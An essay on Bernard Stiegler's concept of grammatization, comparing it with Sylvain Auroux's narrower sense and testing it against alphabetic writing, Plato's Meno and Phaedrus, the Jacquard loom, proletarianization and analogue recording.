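# Bernard Stiegler's concept of grammatization, from writing to digital data

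## From the grammar of languages to Stiegler's general concept

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) used the term grammatization for the process of breaking something continuous, such as speech, a worker's movements or a person's daily habits, into separate marks that people or machines can store, copy and recombine. Stiegler wrote mainly about technology and memory, above all in the series *Technics and Time*, and he used the concept to join the Greek alphabet, the factory machine and the digital database in a single history. He took the word from Sylvain Auroux, a philosopher and historian of linguistics, for whom it meant something narrower and much easier to date.

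### Auroux: equipping a language

Auroux set out his concept in *La révolution technologique de la grammatisation*, which appeared in French in 1994, two years after a Portuguese edition. Joanilho (2004), in *S. Auroux e a Constituição de um Saber sobre a Linguagem*, quotes his definition of grammatizing a language as describing it and equipping it with two technologies, the grammar and the dictionary. Auroux regards these as the pillars of our knowledge about languages to this day. Colombat, in *Du point de vue de l'historien, qu'est-ce qu'une grammaire de référence ?*, sums this up in one word, *outillage*, the tooling of a language.

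The word "tooling" is meant literally. In the interview *The Owl of Minerva takes flight only when dusk begins to gather* (Laplantine and Auroux, 2021), Auroux recalls realizing early on that grammars "were not simply knowledge, they were tools". People used them to standardize communication over a territory, to pass languages on, and to understand difficult texts. People can speak without a grammar book, but a foreigner, a clerk or a missionary who owns one can do things with a language that they couldn't do before, and a state can ask everyone to do them in the same way.

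According to Joanilho, Auroux's history describes two revolutions. The first is writing, in the third millennium BCE, which had to come first because it made language an object people could examine. Auroux thinks that reflection on language starts from problems such as deciphering an old or foreign text, which don't arise for someone who knows a poem by heart. The second revolution is grammatization itself, the mass production of grammars and dictionaries for the world's languages on Greek and Latin models. Missionaries and explorers did much of this work, which ended only in the twentieth century. Auroux ranks grammatization with Neolithic farming and the Industrial Revolution, and he holds that it gave the West a means of knowing other cultures and of dominating them.

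Historians sometimes add the computer processing of language as a third revolution, though Joanilho's review of the book mentions only the two. Ferri (2020), in *De la raison graphique à la raison computationnelle*, counts three: the alphabet, printing, and the digital merger of computing, audiovisual media and telecommunications, for which he cites Stiegler. He also says that Auroux's word originally referred to the appearance of letters, which does not fit the definition that Joanilho quotes. His list is therefore poor evidence for Auroux's own sequence, though it shows fairly well how far Stiegler's sense of the word has since obscured the older one.

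The grammars of French illustrate this process. Fournier and Colombat (2007), in *De grammatica gallica à grammaire françoise*, follow them from John Palsgrave's *Lesclarcissement de la langue francoyse* (1530) to Charles Maupas's *Grammaire et syntaxe françoise* (1607). Their table lists little before Palsgrave except a *Donait* of about 1409, but by Maupas's time there were well over a dozen grammars. Palsgrave, an Englishman, wrote in English. A year later, Jacques Dubois (Sylvius) wrote in Latin so that the English, Germans, Italians and Spaniards could follow him. Louis Meigret wrote in French in 1550, and argued that the language was now rich enough for any art or science, including theology. Most of the others chose their language for practical reasons. Jean Pillot used Latin because he thought a grammar should serve foreigners and beginners, while Maupas used French because he had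 taught pupils from several nations who knew no Latin. After Maupas, grammarians no longer defended their choice of language.

All these grammarians borrowed their framework from Latin grammars, treating sounds and spellings first and parts of speech afterwards. Sylvius gave French the eight Latin parts of speech and left them undefined, since his readers already knew the definitions. Medieval schoolbooks had gone further and taken the French noun *maistre* through six Latin cases (*le maistre*, *du maistre*, *au maistre*, etc.), although the noun itself never changes. Petrus Ramus was the rebel of the group. He boasted of slapping Priscian, the great Latin authority, and defended turns of phrase such as *c'est moy* that neither Greek nor Latin would allow. Seventeenth-century grammars of Amerindian languages, which Auroux read with fascination, used the borrowed categories to judge what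 a language lacked, reporting that some had no verb or no article. This continuity suits Auroux, who speaks of revolutions but distrusts the idea of clean breaks in the history of science, which he compares to spontaneous generation in biology.

A grammarian of French also had to settle what French was. Palsgrave followed the speech of Paris and of the country between the Seine and the Loire. Sylvius, a Picard, recorded Picard and Norman forms and thought it unjust that other Frenchmen laughed at them; Robert Estienne later complained of his Picardisms. (Estienne published a French–Latin dictionary in 1539 and a French grammar in 1557, so that one man supplied both of Auroux's tools.)

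Fournier and Colombat lean towards the view that Renaissance grammarians found the rules of French rather than made them. They treat a "rule" in these books as a principle of description and an aid to learning, and the grammarian as someone looking for regularities that speakers already follow. *Prescription, description and 'artefactualism' in Renaissance vernacular grammar* (2017) presents the opposite case, that the grammarians set out to construct a language, comparable to Latin, out of a shifting mass of dialects. Sylvius describes what he did with the system of French using the Latin verb *invenire*, which means both to discover and to invent, and "usage" in these grammars usually means the usage of the best speakers, with the learned as judges. Meigret and Ramus are harder to reconcile with this view, since Meigret says that he drew his rules from common practice and Ramus calls the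 people the sovereign lord of its language. Still, the constructive reading better explains why grammarians who claimed to follow usage spent so much effort deciding whose usage to follow.

Auroux's word is easy to confuse with *grammaticalization*, the linguists' term for a change inside a language in which an ordinary expression becomes part of the grammar. English *going to*, for example, changed from a phrase about movement into a marker of the future. No one plans such a change, whereas someone has to write a grammar. Linguists have not always used different words for the two. In *grammaticalized v grammaticized* (Dahl, 2019), an exchange on a linguists' mailing list, Dan Slobin recalled that James Matisoff had offered "grammatization" in 1991 as a shorter name for grammaticalization. Aimée Lahaussois then pointed to historians' use of the word, following Auroux. Jocelyne Fernandez-Vest,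 who had worked with Auroux, cautioned that grammar tools are only one influence on how a language evolves, because speakers do not automatically adopt what the tools contain.

### What Stiegler changed

Stiegler was using the word "grammatization" in his books by 2004 at the latest. Tinnell (2015) opens *Grammatization*, an article in *Computers and Composition* 37, with a sentence from *The Decadence of Industrial Democracies*, first published in French that year. In it, Stiegler writes of a "form of grammatization" under way at the birth of the West. His most compact definition is in the essay *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis*, published by Ars Industrialis, the association he helped to found. He defines grammatization there as the process that makes discrete the currents and continuities which shape people's lives, and adds that "writing, as the discretization of the flux of speech, is a stage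 of grammatisation". To discretize something continuous is to divide it into separate units that one can tell apart, repeat and recombine.

For Auroux, writing came before grammatization and made it possible, whereas Stiegler counts writing itself as a case of grammatization. People had been writing French for nearly seven centuries when Palsgrave published his grammar. The language had barely been grammatized by 1500 on Auroux's definition, but on Stiegler's, the first scribe who spelled out a French sentence in Latin letters had already grammatized it.

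Stiegler also extends grammatization beyond language. He argues that with the Industrial Revolution it passes from speech to the body, as machines reproduce workers' gestures. Recording then extends it to what people see and hear, and digital systems extend it to behaviour in general by profiling users. He also includes the biological memory of the genome, with biotechnology as a recent stage.

Stiegler and Auroux both think that a technique for describing people's activity gives power over it, and Stiegler's companies use profiles much as Auroux's missionaries used grammars. But extending the concept also loses a good deal. A grammar is explicit knowledge, because someone has worked out how the parts of a language combine and written it down. Stiegler's concept also covers alphabets, which supply units without describing how words combine, and machines, which can repeat a gesture for a worker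 who understands nothing of their design. Auroux's thesis can also be checked against dated books, language by language. Stiegler's covers so much that, for each new application, one must show that there was a continuous flow to begin with and that the result consists of separate, repeatable marks.

The extension rests partly on the work of Jacques Derrida, Stiegler's teacher. In *Of Grammatology* (1967), Derrida widened "writing" to cover any mark that still works when its maker is absent. Tinnell calls such a unit a *gramme*, from the Greek for a written mark, and includes technical gestures if people can repeat them away from their origin. He compares the place of the gramme in Stiegler's thought to that of atoms in physics. Derrida also contributed the idea of the "supplement", an aid that seems added to something complete but was necessary to it all along, as notes and books are to memory.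 Stiegler describes grammatization as the history of the supplement. He wants to connect Derrida's general logic to specific dates and machines, an ambition that also led the two to quarrel over the alphabet.

### Memory inside and outside the body

The definition rests on a theory of memory, which a melody can illustrate. When the fourth note of a tune sounds, the third has stopped, but the listener still holds it as just past. The philosopher Edmund Husserl called this primary retention in his lectures on the consciousness of time. Without it, the listener would hear isolated notes and no tune. Recalling the tune the next day is secondary retention, or recollection in the ordinary sense. Stiegler adds tertiary retention, which is memory held in an object outside the body. Sheet music or a record, for example, keeps the tune while nobody is hearing it or thinking of it.

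Stiegler is interested in how the three kinds of retention act on each other. When someone plays the same record twice, the disc has not changed, but the second hearing differs from the first because the listener now remembers the tune, notices other things in it and expects what is coming. This expectation, formed from what the mind has retained, is called protention. Recollection has shaped perception, and the record makes this visible, since two live performances would have differed anyway. If Stiegler is right, whoever makes the records, or the books, has some influence on what people will notice and expect. Grammatization produces tertiary retentions made of separate units. Sheet music, with its fixed set of signs, is a clear example, and the groove of a record is a much less obvious one.

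Stiegler gives this kind of memory a very long past, drawing on the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan. Leroi-Gourhan uses the term "exteriorization" for the way humans transfer to objects functions that other animals carry in their bodies. Ars Industrialis' essay illustrates this with Zinjanthropus, an australopithecine about 1.75 million years old, discovered at Olduvai in 1959. It walked upright, which left its hands free to make tools, so stone could replace teeth and claws for attack and defence. Palaeontologists now usually credit the early Olduvai tools to another species, *Homo habilis*, but this doesn't affect the argument, since *Homo habilis* walked upright too. On this account, brains and tools developed together up to the Neanderthals, after which the brain hardly changed while techniques changed enormously. This claim about the brain is stronger than Stiegler needs, because it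 would be enough for him that tools have changed far faster than bodies.

He concludes that humans have a kind of memory that other animals lack. The genome carries the memory of the species, and the nervous system carries what an individual learns, which is lost when the individual dies. A shaped flint keeps something of the gestures that shaped it, and another person can learn from it, so individual experience passes down the generations without going through the genes. Stiegler calls this epiphylogenetic memory.

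Stiegler also makes the bolder claim that the inner mind takes shape through putting its contents outside itself, rather than existing complete beforehand. His example is the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, who works out a geometrical proof with the help of a figure drawn in the sand. The boy's attention slips from one thing to the next, and the drawing keeps each result in view while he goes on to another step. The example supports the view that such a learner needs a drawing for this kind of proof. It hardly establishes that all thinking depends on external marks, but the concept of grammatization does not require that broader thesis.

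A flint tool keeps a memory of the technique only by accident, because its maker wanted to cut meat. It is therefore not yet grammatization, which belongs to the history of techniques made deliberately to keep memory, or mnemotechnics. According to Stiegler, these appear in the late Palaeolithic, with pictures that supported ritual stories and tattoos that served for calculation. The essay is imprecise about when grammatization starts. In one place it begins with mnemotechnics as such, but in another its proper conditions arrive only with the Neolithic and lead from number signs and state records to the letter.

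An Indian text shows why it is useful to distinguish the deliberate keeping of memory from the division into units. Colombat's selection of historic grammars includes the *Padapāṭha* of Śākalya, which gives the continuous text of the *Rigveda* hymns word by word, as a separate recitation meant to protect the sacred text. It contains no rules or theory, yet it gave the notion of a "word" a precise content from sound alone. The recitation clearly divides the text, but reciters can keep the units in their trained memory without storing anything outside the body. Stiegler's concept, in its full sense, requires both division and external storage, which the flint provides without dividing anything.

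### Two questions for any case

Tinnell limits this broad concept by asking which flow a supposed grammatization breaks down and which new set of marks appears. He adds that the new marks always transform the flow they came from, but this further claim needs its own evidence, as Fernandez-Vest's remark about reluctant speakers suggests. Auroux's own case fits Tinnell's two questions reasonably well. The flow is the spread of dialects that shaded into one another across France, and the marks are the listed forms and rules of a single French.

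A simpler example is a spoken sentence put into letters, such as "Bring back the bread." The flow is a stream of sound in which the tongue and lips never stop moving and most of the words run together without a gap. The new marks are seventeen letters of twelve kinds, with spaces between the words. The letter *b* occurs three times, so the spelling treats three physically different sounds as the same. Ferri distinguishes the physical sound, the phonemes (units that separate one word from another and mean nothing alone) and the combinations that carry meaning. An alphabet roughly records the phonemes, though English spelling does not always match them one to one, and uses two letters for the single vowel of *bread*. A writer can copy these units exactly or recombine them. Replacing *b* with *t*, for example, turns *bread* into *tread*. The letters do not record the speaker's accent, pace or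 impatience, so someone who finds the note a week later has to imagine them.

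## Alphabetic writing as the first model

Stiegler considers the alphabet the first technique to record speech exactly. He calls such a recording an orthothesis, from the Greek *orthotēs* (exactness) and *thesis* (a setting down). In the Ars Industrialis essay, he explains that alphabetic writing records the past time of speech exactly, in spatial form. The exactness concerns the wording, since a written note leaves out its author's accent and impatience. Stiegler argues that someone who reads Plato's *Meno* in Greek today meets Plato's thought itself rather than a vague image of it.

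Such a reader has a copy of a copy, since the oldest surviving manuscript of the whole dialogue dates from the late ninth century CE, more than twelve hundred years after Plato. But this helps Stiegler's case, because a picture changes a little each time someone redraws it, whereas a scribe who recognizes a badly formed alpha writes a good one. Scribes make mistakes, but scholars who compare manuscripts can often find and correct them.

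In *On the praxis of writing time*, Nethersole illustrates the difference with a poem. A listener has to rely on its rhythm, rhyme and repeated sounds to remember it, while a reader can relax that effort and see the grammar on the page. Stiegler denies that the earliest picture-signs gave people this freedom. According to Roberts in *Stiegler Reading Derrida*, Stiegler follows Jean Bottéro, a historian of Mesopotamia, in holding that pictographic tablets remain obscure even to someone who knows the code. A drawing of an ox beside four strokes might concern a sale, a tax or a sacrifice, and only people who know the event can tell which, whereas people who weren't there can read an alphabetic record.

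The alphabet also has fewer than thirty signs, so almost anyone can learn it. Learners spend some years turning their own memory into a reading instrument, and afterwards they need no specialist or machine to decode a text for them. Stiegler adds that nobody can become a reader in this sense without also becoming able to write. This claim oversimplifies the history. Vlieghe (2015), in *Traditional and digital literacy*, notes that for a long time pupils mainly learned to recite texts they already knew by heart, and that far fewer learned to write. Schools began to teach reading and writing together only in the nineteenth century, once cheap paper and metal pens were widely available.

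### Laws that citizens could check

In *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019*, Stiegler (2020) connects this skill with the Greek city, drawing on the classicists Jean-Pierre Vernant and Marcel Detienne. In the Mycenaean kingdoms of the second millennium BCE, writing belonged to palace scribes, and it vanished with the palaces. Vernant dates its return to towards the end of the ninth century, when the Greeks adopted a phonetic script from the Phoenicians, and this time writing became part of the common culture. Kings had previously spoken the law. At the beginning of the sixth century, Solon wrote laws for Athens that were displayed on rotating wooden beams in a public building, where a judge and an accused man could check the same words.

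Stiegler holds that fixing a text in writing leads to more arguments, since people who have identical words in front of them can dispute what the words mean. By the late sixth century lawgivers were referring from one law to another, which gave interpreters a whole body of law to work on. Philosophers likewise discussed each other's ideas. Anaximander discussed those of Thales, and Anaximenes those of Anaximander. For Stiegler, the citizens of such a city formed "a community living in the critical knowledge of its rules of life".

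But written law also weakened the authority of custom, because anyone can see that a person made the rule and might have made it differently. Stiegler finds this danger of arbitrary law in Sophocles' *Antigone*. Fewer people gained from writing than he suggests, since women and slaves were not citizens, and Tinnell describes the early students of writing as an elite.

### The boy and the square

Stiegler's favourite evidence that thinking needs outside help comes from the slave boy in the *Meno*, one of the people this city excluded. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for something without knowing what it is, since they would not recognize it if they found it. Socrates replies that the immortal soul has already learned everything and forgotten it, so learning is anamnesis, recollection by one's own thinking. To show this, he asks the boy, who has never studied geometry, to find the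 side of a square with twice the area of a given one.

The given square has sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, so the new one must have an area of eight. The boy first doubles the side, but a side of four feet gives sixteen square feet. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. Socrates puts four of the original squares together into one large square and draws a diagonal across each, so the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square in half, and the tilted square consists of four such halves, so its area is eight and the side the boy was looking for is the diagonal of the original square.

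Socrates holds that the boy found this knowledge in himself. Stiegler replies that he could do so only through hypomnesis, or remembering with an external aid, here the drawing that kept each step in view. The aid is therefore part of the recollection, and Plato was wrong to oppose the two in later dialogues.

The geometry supports Stiegler more strongly than he suggests. The diagonal is √8 feet long, which no whole number or fraction expresses exactly, so the boy cannot state the answer in any number he knows. He can only point to the line, so it has to be drawn. Stiegler gets one detail wrong, though. He has the boy trace the figure in the sand, but in Plato, Socrates draws it while the boy answers questions. The scene shows a learner thinking with an aid that a teacher has prepared, which is also how most people first meet writing. It involves no letters, so it supports Stiegler's general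 view of external memory but not his special claim for the alphabet.

### Remedy and poison

Plato attacks external aids to memory in the *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth offered King Thamus the art of writing as a *pharmakon*, a drug, for memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that writing will make people forgetful, because they will trust external marks instead of exercising their memories. He says writing is a drug only for reminding (*hypomnesis*), and that Theuth's pupils will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a written speech just gets the same words back. Stiegler thinks Plato's real target is the sophists, paid teachers of rhetoric who, in Plato's view, used writing to persuade people without knowing anything.

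Derrida replied in "Plato's Pharmacy" (1968). *Pharmakon* means both remedy and poison, and a translator who chooses one of these words hides that Theuth and Thamus are arguing over the same drug. Derrida also points out that Socrates describes the better kind of speech as *written* in the learner's soul. Plato thus needs writing as his model for the living memory he wants to protect from it. If remembering already depends on repeatable traces, as Derrida holds, there is no pure inner memory for writing to corrupt.

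Stiegler agrees with Thamus that people lose knowledge when they hand it over to an object, as anyone who loses a phone with all their friends' numbers in it finds out. But he also agrees with Derrida that memory without aids is not an option. Stiegler argues that Plato's own method of reasoning depended on writing, so Plato could not master writing from outside. Plato still tries to do so in the *Republic*, by putting every technique under the control of philosophers. In Stiegler's view, the tragic poets had known better, because they saw the danger as permanent and managed it with constant care.

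Stiegler was already pursuing this quarrel with Plato in 1985, when his essay *technology and media* (Stiegler, 2025) first appeared in French. In it he calls Greek writing the first "new technology" and accuses philosophers of denying it. Johnson, in *The Prehistory of Technology*, describes how Stiegler took up the theme from his teacher, Derrida. Derrida wrote about the repression of writing in Western philosophy, and Stiegler about the repression of technology.

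The idea of the pharmakon helps expose a common inconsistency. Nicholas Carr, in his book *The Shallows*, praises writing for making deep reading possible but warns that a computer's fixed ones and zeros are nothing like living memory. Stiegler replies that ink on papyrus was nothing like living memory either, which was Thamus's objection to writing. Taken alone, though, the word explains little, since fire and wine also both help and harm. It becomes informative when someone specifies which knowledge people lose and which they gain. For instance, readers who no longer learn Homer by heart lose a trained memory, but they can lay two passages side by side and notice a contradiction.

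### Printing

Printing increased these effects from the fifteenth century onwards. Stiegler calls it the first mechanical technique of reproduction, and he stresses the aids that readers needed once books became numerous, such as page numbers, tables of contents, indexes and library catalogues. An index depends on discretization in two ways: readers look up words by the fixed order of the letters, and every copy of an edition has the same words on the same page. Readers could now use the book to find a passage instead of remembering where it was.

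Following the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, Stiegler attributes the Reformation to printing, which let ordinary people read Luther's German Bible for themselves. He also follows Max Weber in connecting the circulation of account books with the rise of capitalism. The link to printing is weaker here, because Italian merchants kept double-entry accounts by hand well before Gutenberg.

### The dispute with Derrida

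Derrida avoided giving the alphabet a special place because he wanted to break with a philosophical prejudice. He argued that philosophers had always preferred speech to writing, and had therefore ranked alphabetic writing above other kinds, as the closest to the voice. He also pointed out that the division between phonetic and other scripts is unclear, since cuneiform has signs for sounds as well as for ideas.

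In *Technics and Time, 2* (2008; French original 1996), Stiegler complains that Derrida blurs or even denies what is specific to alphabetic writing, although Derrida himself calls phonetic writing the historical origin of philosophy and science. Stiegler tries to avoid the old prejudice by changing the criterion. He says the alphabet is special because it records exactly, so that people can read a text outside the situation in which someone wrote it, and not because it is close to the voice. In his view, Derrida had worked out the logic of the supplement but neglected its history.

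Derrida gave his answer in *Echographies*, a book of interviews between him and Stiegler. He argued that whatever makes understanding possible cannot itself be understood, and so technics "is not intelligible". Stiegler objected that technics helps to construct sense, and Derrida repeated that the origin of sense has no sense itself. Roberts turns this into a question for Stiegler, asking how anyone can have a theory or a history of technics if technics makes all theory and history possible.

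The philosopher Richard Beardsworth sides with Stiegler. He finds Derrida's response unsatisfying because Stiegler wanted to trace how these conditions of thought had changed over time, and Derrida only repeated familiar claims. Roberts answers that people can trace an inheritance only with the techniques through which they inherit anything, so Stiegler would need a genealogy of genealogy.

This objection is strong against a complete account of technics from the outside, which nobody could give, but much weaker against comparisons of particular techniques. Linguists describe language in language, and a historian who writes alphabetically can still find out what a Sumerian scribe could do with a clay tablet. Roberts says only that such knowledge has limits, and he warns against confusing the history of technology with claims about the conditions of all knowledge. Grammatization can still be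 defended as a history of particular techniques, but Stiegler's larger thesis, that technics constitutes the human mind, is more vulnerable to the objection.

### How special was Greece?

If what counts is exact wording, whatever its relation to the voice, then Stiegler's answer to Derrida makes it harder to single out the alphabet, because other scripts also record exact wording. A reader of classical Chinese can recover the wording of a text more than two thousand years old without knowing how its author pronounced it. Mature cuneiform also recorded full sentences, unlike the early tablets in Bottéro's comparison. In the eighteenth century BCE, King Hammurabi of Babylon put up his laws on a stone pillar and invited anyone who had been wronged to have them read aloud.

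Hammurabi's subjects, however, needed someone to read for them, and Stiegler can still point to this difference. Following Detienne, he says that even a scribe had to puzzle out ambiguous cuneiform signs, while a Greek citizen needed no expert to read a decree. Vlieghe similarly notes that pupils learn basic alphabetic reading in a year or two, whereas learning the Chinese script takes them all of primary and secondary school. He admits, though, that some Chinese characters also indicate sounds. The alphabet's advantage is one of degree, and people benefit from it only if someone teaches them to read.

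Auroux objects to the special place of Greece in the history of knowledge. In his interview with Laplantine, he says that he never fully accepted the story of a "miraculous birth" of universal scientific thought in the Greek world. Chinese scholars also built up abstract knowledge about language, and he doesn't see why it should be less interesting than the Greek grammar of Dionysius Thrax, which is only twenty pages long. India is an even harder case for Stiegler. Around the fifth or fourth century BCE, Pāṇini analysed Sanskrit in nearly four thousand short rules, which his successors learned by heart, and some historians doubt that he used writing at all. (This is awkward for Auroux too, since he thinks that writing had to come first.)

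In a related dispute over what literacy did to people's minds, Jack Goody, Eric Havelock and Walter Ong argued that it transformed thought. As Tinnell summarizes Havelock, Greek students who could store words in writing no longer had to recite them regularly and identify with them emotionally, so they could turn to exercises in abstraction. The psychologist David Olson, whose work Vlieghe discusses, adds that writers learn to put their whole meaning into the words because readers can't hear their tone or see their faces.

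Critics in the movement called New Literacy Studies reply that reading and writing have no single effect of their own, because people learn them as parts of different social practices. A 1981 study by the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole provides good evidence for this. They tested the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn a local script outside school. Those who knew only this script showed no general advantage in abstract reasoning over people who couldn't read, though they did better on a few tasks close to their use of it. Olson answers that any use of writing requires learning its form, which makes people aware of the sounds, syllables and word parts in their own speech. This claim is much narrower than the idea that writing creates a new kind of mind, but easier to defend.

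Stiegler cites Havelock and Ong for the claim that Plato's reasoning depended on writing, though he suspects they missed the real dynamics because they confused Socrates with Plato. He also cites Maryanne Wolf and Stanislas Dehaene, whose research indicates that learning to read reorganizes the brain. But learning to read Chinese, which is not alphabetic, also does this.

If the alphabet is less exceptional than Stiegler holds, he can keep the concept of grammatization and most of what he says about the pharmakon, because both apply to any script. But his history would have to begin in several places, with scripts that divide speech into words, syllables or single sounds, and he could no longer derive philosophy and the self-governing city from one technique. The Greeks also needed assemblies, courts and a habit of public argument. Anyone who claims that a later recording technique transformed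 politics has to look for similar conditions.

Auroux thinks the West became truly distinctive through the grammars that Europeans wrote for the world's languages from the fifteenth century on, more than two thousand years after the Greeks adopted their alphabet. He knows of nothing comparable in China or India, though he allows that there may have been many small Chinese manuals that historians know little about. If he is right, Europe owed its peculiar position to grammatization in his own sense.

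## Machines that repeat gestures, images and sounds

Stiegler holds that grammatization concerned language until the Industrial Revolution, when it extended to workers' bodies. Engineers broke a movement down into parts and built machines that could reproduce those parts, and so repeat the movement without the worker. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he treats the machine tool as a stage comparable to writing and traces it to the automata of the French engineer Jacques de Vaucanson.

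In 1738, Vaucanson showed in Paris the automaton that made his name, a life-sized figure that played a real flute. To build it, he had to work out separately what a flautist does with breath, lips, tongue and fingers. Bellows supplied the air, and pins on a turning cylinder moved levers for the lips, tongue and fingers at the right moments. In the 1740s he designed an automatic silk loom on similar principles. Few people used it, but Joseph-Marie Jacquard of Lyon drew on it about sixty years later.

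### The Jacquard loom

To weave plain cloth, a weaver raises half of the lengthwise threads (the warp), passes the crosswise thread (the weft) through the gap, then repeats this with the other half. Weaving a flower in silk is much harder, because a different set of warp threads has to rise for each pass. On the older drawloom, an assistant raised them by pulling cords. Someone had set the order beforehand by tying loops around the cords.

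Jacquard's device of 1804 used a chain of stiff punched cards to control which threads a loom raised. There is one card for each pass of the weft, and one place on the card for each hook that raises threads. A needle presses against each place. If there is a hole, the needle goes through, and a rising bar catches its hook and lifts the threads. If there is no hole, the card pushes the needle back, the hook misses the bar and the threads stay down. To make the cards, a designer painted the pattern on squared paper, and a card-cutter turned each row of squares into holes. A silk portrait of Jacquard, woven in Lyon in 1839, took about 24,000 cards.

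To answer Tinnell's two questions, the flow here is the assistant's continual reaching and pulling, and the new marks are the holes and blanks. They behave much like letters, since a card-cutter can copy them exactly and a weaver can reorder the cards. But they record only which threads should rise, not how an arm moves. The pattern was already in separate units, because at every crossing in a woven cloth one thread passes either over or under the other. The loops on the drawloom had also already stored the pattern outside anyone's memory. Jacquard added a machine that could respond to the marks by itself. It replaced the assistant, while the weaver still threw the shuttle, beat the weft into place and watched the tension of the threads.

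### Loss of know-how

Stiegler uses the term proletarianization for the loss of knowledge that occurs when a skill passes into a machine. He finds an early account of it in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), which warns that people who spend their lives on a few simple operations sink into a "torpor" of mind. Smith blames the division of labour for this, although Ars Industrialis' essay describes his account as an analysis of what the machine does to the worker's mind. The workers in his pin factory split the making of a pin into about eighteen operations and did much of it by hand. This correction is useful to Stiegler because it suggests that people start to lose a skill when someone divides it into parts, before any machine arrives. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines, held a similar view. *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*,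 an article in *Radical Philosophy*, cites Matteo Pasquinelli's summary of Babbage's view, which is that a new machine imitates and replaces an earlier division of labour.

Stiegler's main source is Karl Marx, especially the "Fragment on Machines" in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58. Marx observes that a craftsman brings a tool to life with his own skill, whereas in a factory the skill is in the machine and the worker only watches over it. In *Pharmacologie et prolétarisation*, Stiegler (2014) calls such a machine a "mechanical tertiary retention". He compares the worker to the pupils in the *Phaedrus* who rely on written words they have never made their own, and concludes that Socrates was the first thinker of proletarianization.

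This comparison raises a difficulty, because Stiegler also thinks that knowledge depends on people putting it into objects. He answers that people normally take it back in, as when a geometer writes down a proof and a student learns it from the page. Proletarianization is the exception, in which knowledge goes into a system and the people who work with the system never have to learn it.

Marx defined the proletariat differently. His proletarians own no means of production, so they have to sell their labour to someone who does. The owner exploits them by keeping the difference between the value they produce and the wage they receive. If a spinner adds enough value in six hours to cover a day's wage but works for twelve, the other six hours are unpaid, however skilled the spinner is. Stiegler writes that "the proletariat is not the working class", and applies the term to everyone who serves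 systems that hold the knowledge they have lost. His definition includes a well-paid manager who just follows a computer's instructions, but not a master engraver working for wages.

The *Radical Philosophy* article objects that Stiegler puts technology where Marx put class and profit. For instance, he dates the Industrial Revolution from James Watt's meeting with the entrepreneur Matthew Boulton, and leaves out the cheap labour that helped steam replace water power. The article traces part of the problem to a footnote in *Capital* that inspired Stiegler, in which Marx calls for a critical history of technology. In the German, Marx clearly treats technology as revealing the social relations of production, but readers of the French translation could take him to mean that these relations originate in technology.

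Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French activist group critical of technology, recalls that the silk workers of Lyon threw stones at Vaucanson, and says they did so because they refused to be stripped of their know-how. But they rioted in 1744, before he had built his loom, against new trade rules that favoured the merchants over small master weavers. In 1831, when many silk workers used Jacquard looms, they rose again because merchants would not pay an agreed minimum rate. These weavers were highly skilled, and the masters among them owned their looms, but the merchants could hold down their earnings because they controlled the silk and the orders. The loss of know-how that Stiegler identifies is a real harm, which Marx also describes, but workers can be exploited without losing their know-how.

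### Receiving without producing

In the same century, inventors learned to record light and sound. Stiegler counts photography and sound recording as orthotheses, exact forms of recording, like the alphabet. He says that someone who plays a recording of the actress Sarah Bernhardt is certain of hearing her voice itself, and that someone who looks at Nadar's photograph of Baudelaire is certain of seeing his face itself.

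Literate people code and decode alphabetic writing themselves, after long training, but with records machines do both. One machine turns the sound into a groove and another turns the groove back into sound. Listeners need no training and can enjoy records without being able to make one. Stiegler argues that this allowed industry to separate producers from consumers.

He contrasts this with conversation, where people who understand a language can normally also speak it, and gradually change it by speaking. When people who receive messages can also produce them, and so help change the setting they communicate in, Stiegler calls that setting an associated milieu. (He borrows the term from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who used it for machines that make use of their surroundings, such as a tidal turbine that the sea both drives and cools.) Cinema and broadcasting create a dissociated milieu,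 where a few people make the images and everyone else watches.

Economic pressures widened the gap. A television picture costs so much to make that only an audience of millions can pay for it. Manufacturers also had to keep persuading people to want new products, and broadcasting let them do so. A film or a programme, like Husserl's melody, exists only while it runs, so a viewer who follows a two-hour film gives it two hours of conscious life. Through broadcasting, millions of people spend the same two hours watching the same film, and the schedules give their days a common rhythm. Stiegler concludes that industry can synchronize the attention of whole audiences and lead them to adopt new behaviour. In his view, consumers lose *savoir-vivre*, the knowledge of how to live, much as workers had lost their know-how.

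The history of these machines suggests that the way they coded sound did less to separate producers from listeners than how people sold and regulated them. Edison's phonograph of 1877 and many later cylinder machines could record as well as play. Emile Berliner's gramophone, whose discs eventually took over the home market, could only play, although it too was an analogue machine that used a groove. Many early radio amateurs transmitted as well as listened, until governments reserved most frequencies for other uses. Machine decoding made the separation possible, which is all that Stiegler's wording strictly claims, but companies and governments brought it about.

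Stiegler's claim about synchronized attention also needs more support than he gives it. People who watch the same programme may take different things from it because, according to his own theory of memory, each viewer's past shapes what they notice. He could reply that people who watch the same channels every night come to share much of their past too. This is plausible for advertising jingles, but less so for a news report about a strike, which a striker and a factory owner will watch with very different memories.

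### Is a groove a mark?

By Stiegler's definition, grammatization produces separate units, but the groove of a record is a continuous wavy line that follows the vibrations of the sound, with nothing like the letters of an alphabet. The tones of a photographic print also shade into one another.

In "The Discrete Image", an essay in *Echographies*, Stiegler argues that the apparent continuity of an analogue image is a "reality effect", and that the image "is always already discrete". A photograph consists of grains, and the photographer has chosen how to frame the scene and what to keep in focus. A film is a series of still pictures, and directors and editors work to hide the joins. He says Hollywood left the work of breaking movement down into shots to the producers, while the audience could only put the shots together.

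The concept of grammatization fits cinema well, because an editor can copy a shot, move it or use it twice, but it fits a single photograph badly. The grains in a photograph are separate, but no two count as the same sign, as every *b* in a text does. Choosing a frame selects part of a scene without dividing it into units. A scribe copying a text can restore a badly formed letter, whereas each analogue copy of a print or record adds a little blur or noise, and the copier has no set of signs by which to correct it.

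Stiegler partly concedes the point in the same essay when he says that digitization works by "discretizing the continuous". He explains that viewers of an analogue photograph spontaneously believe that what they see was once in front of the camera. Once anyone can break an image into units and alter them, viewers also have to consider that it may not have been. This change would be hard to explain if photographs had always been discrete in the same sense.

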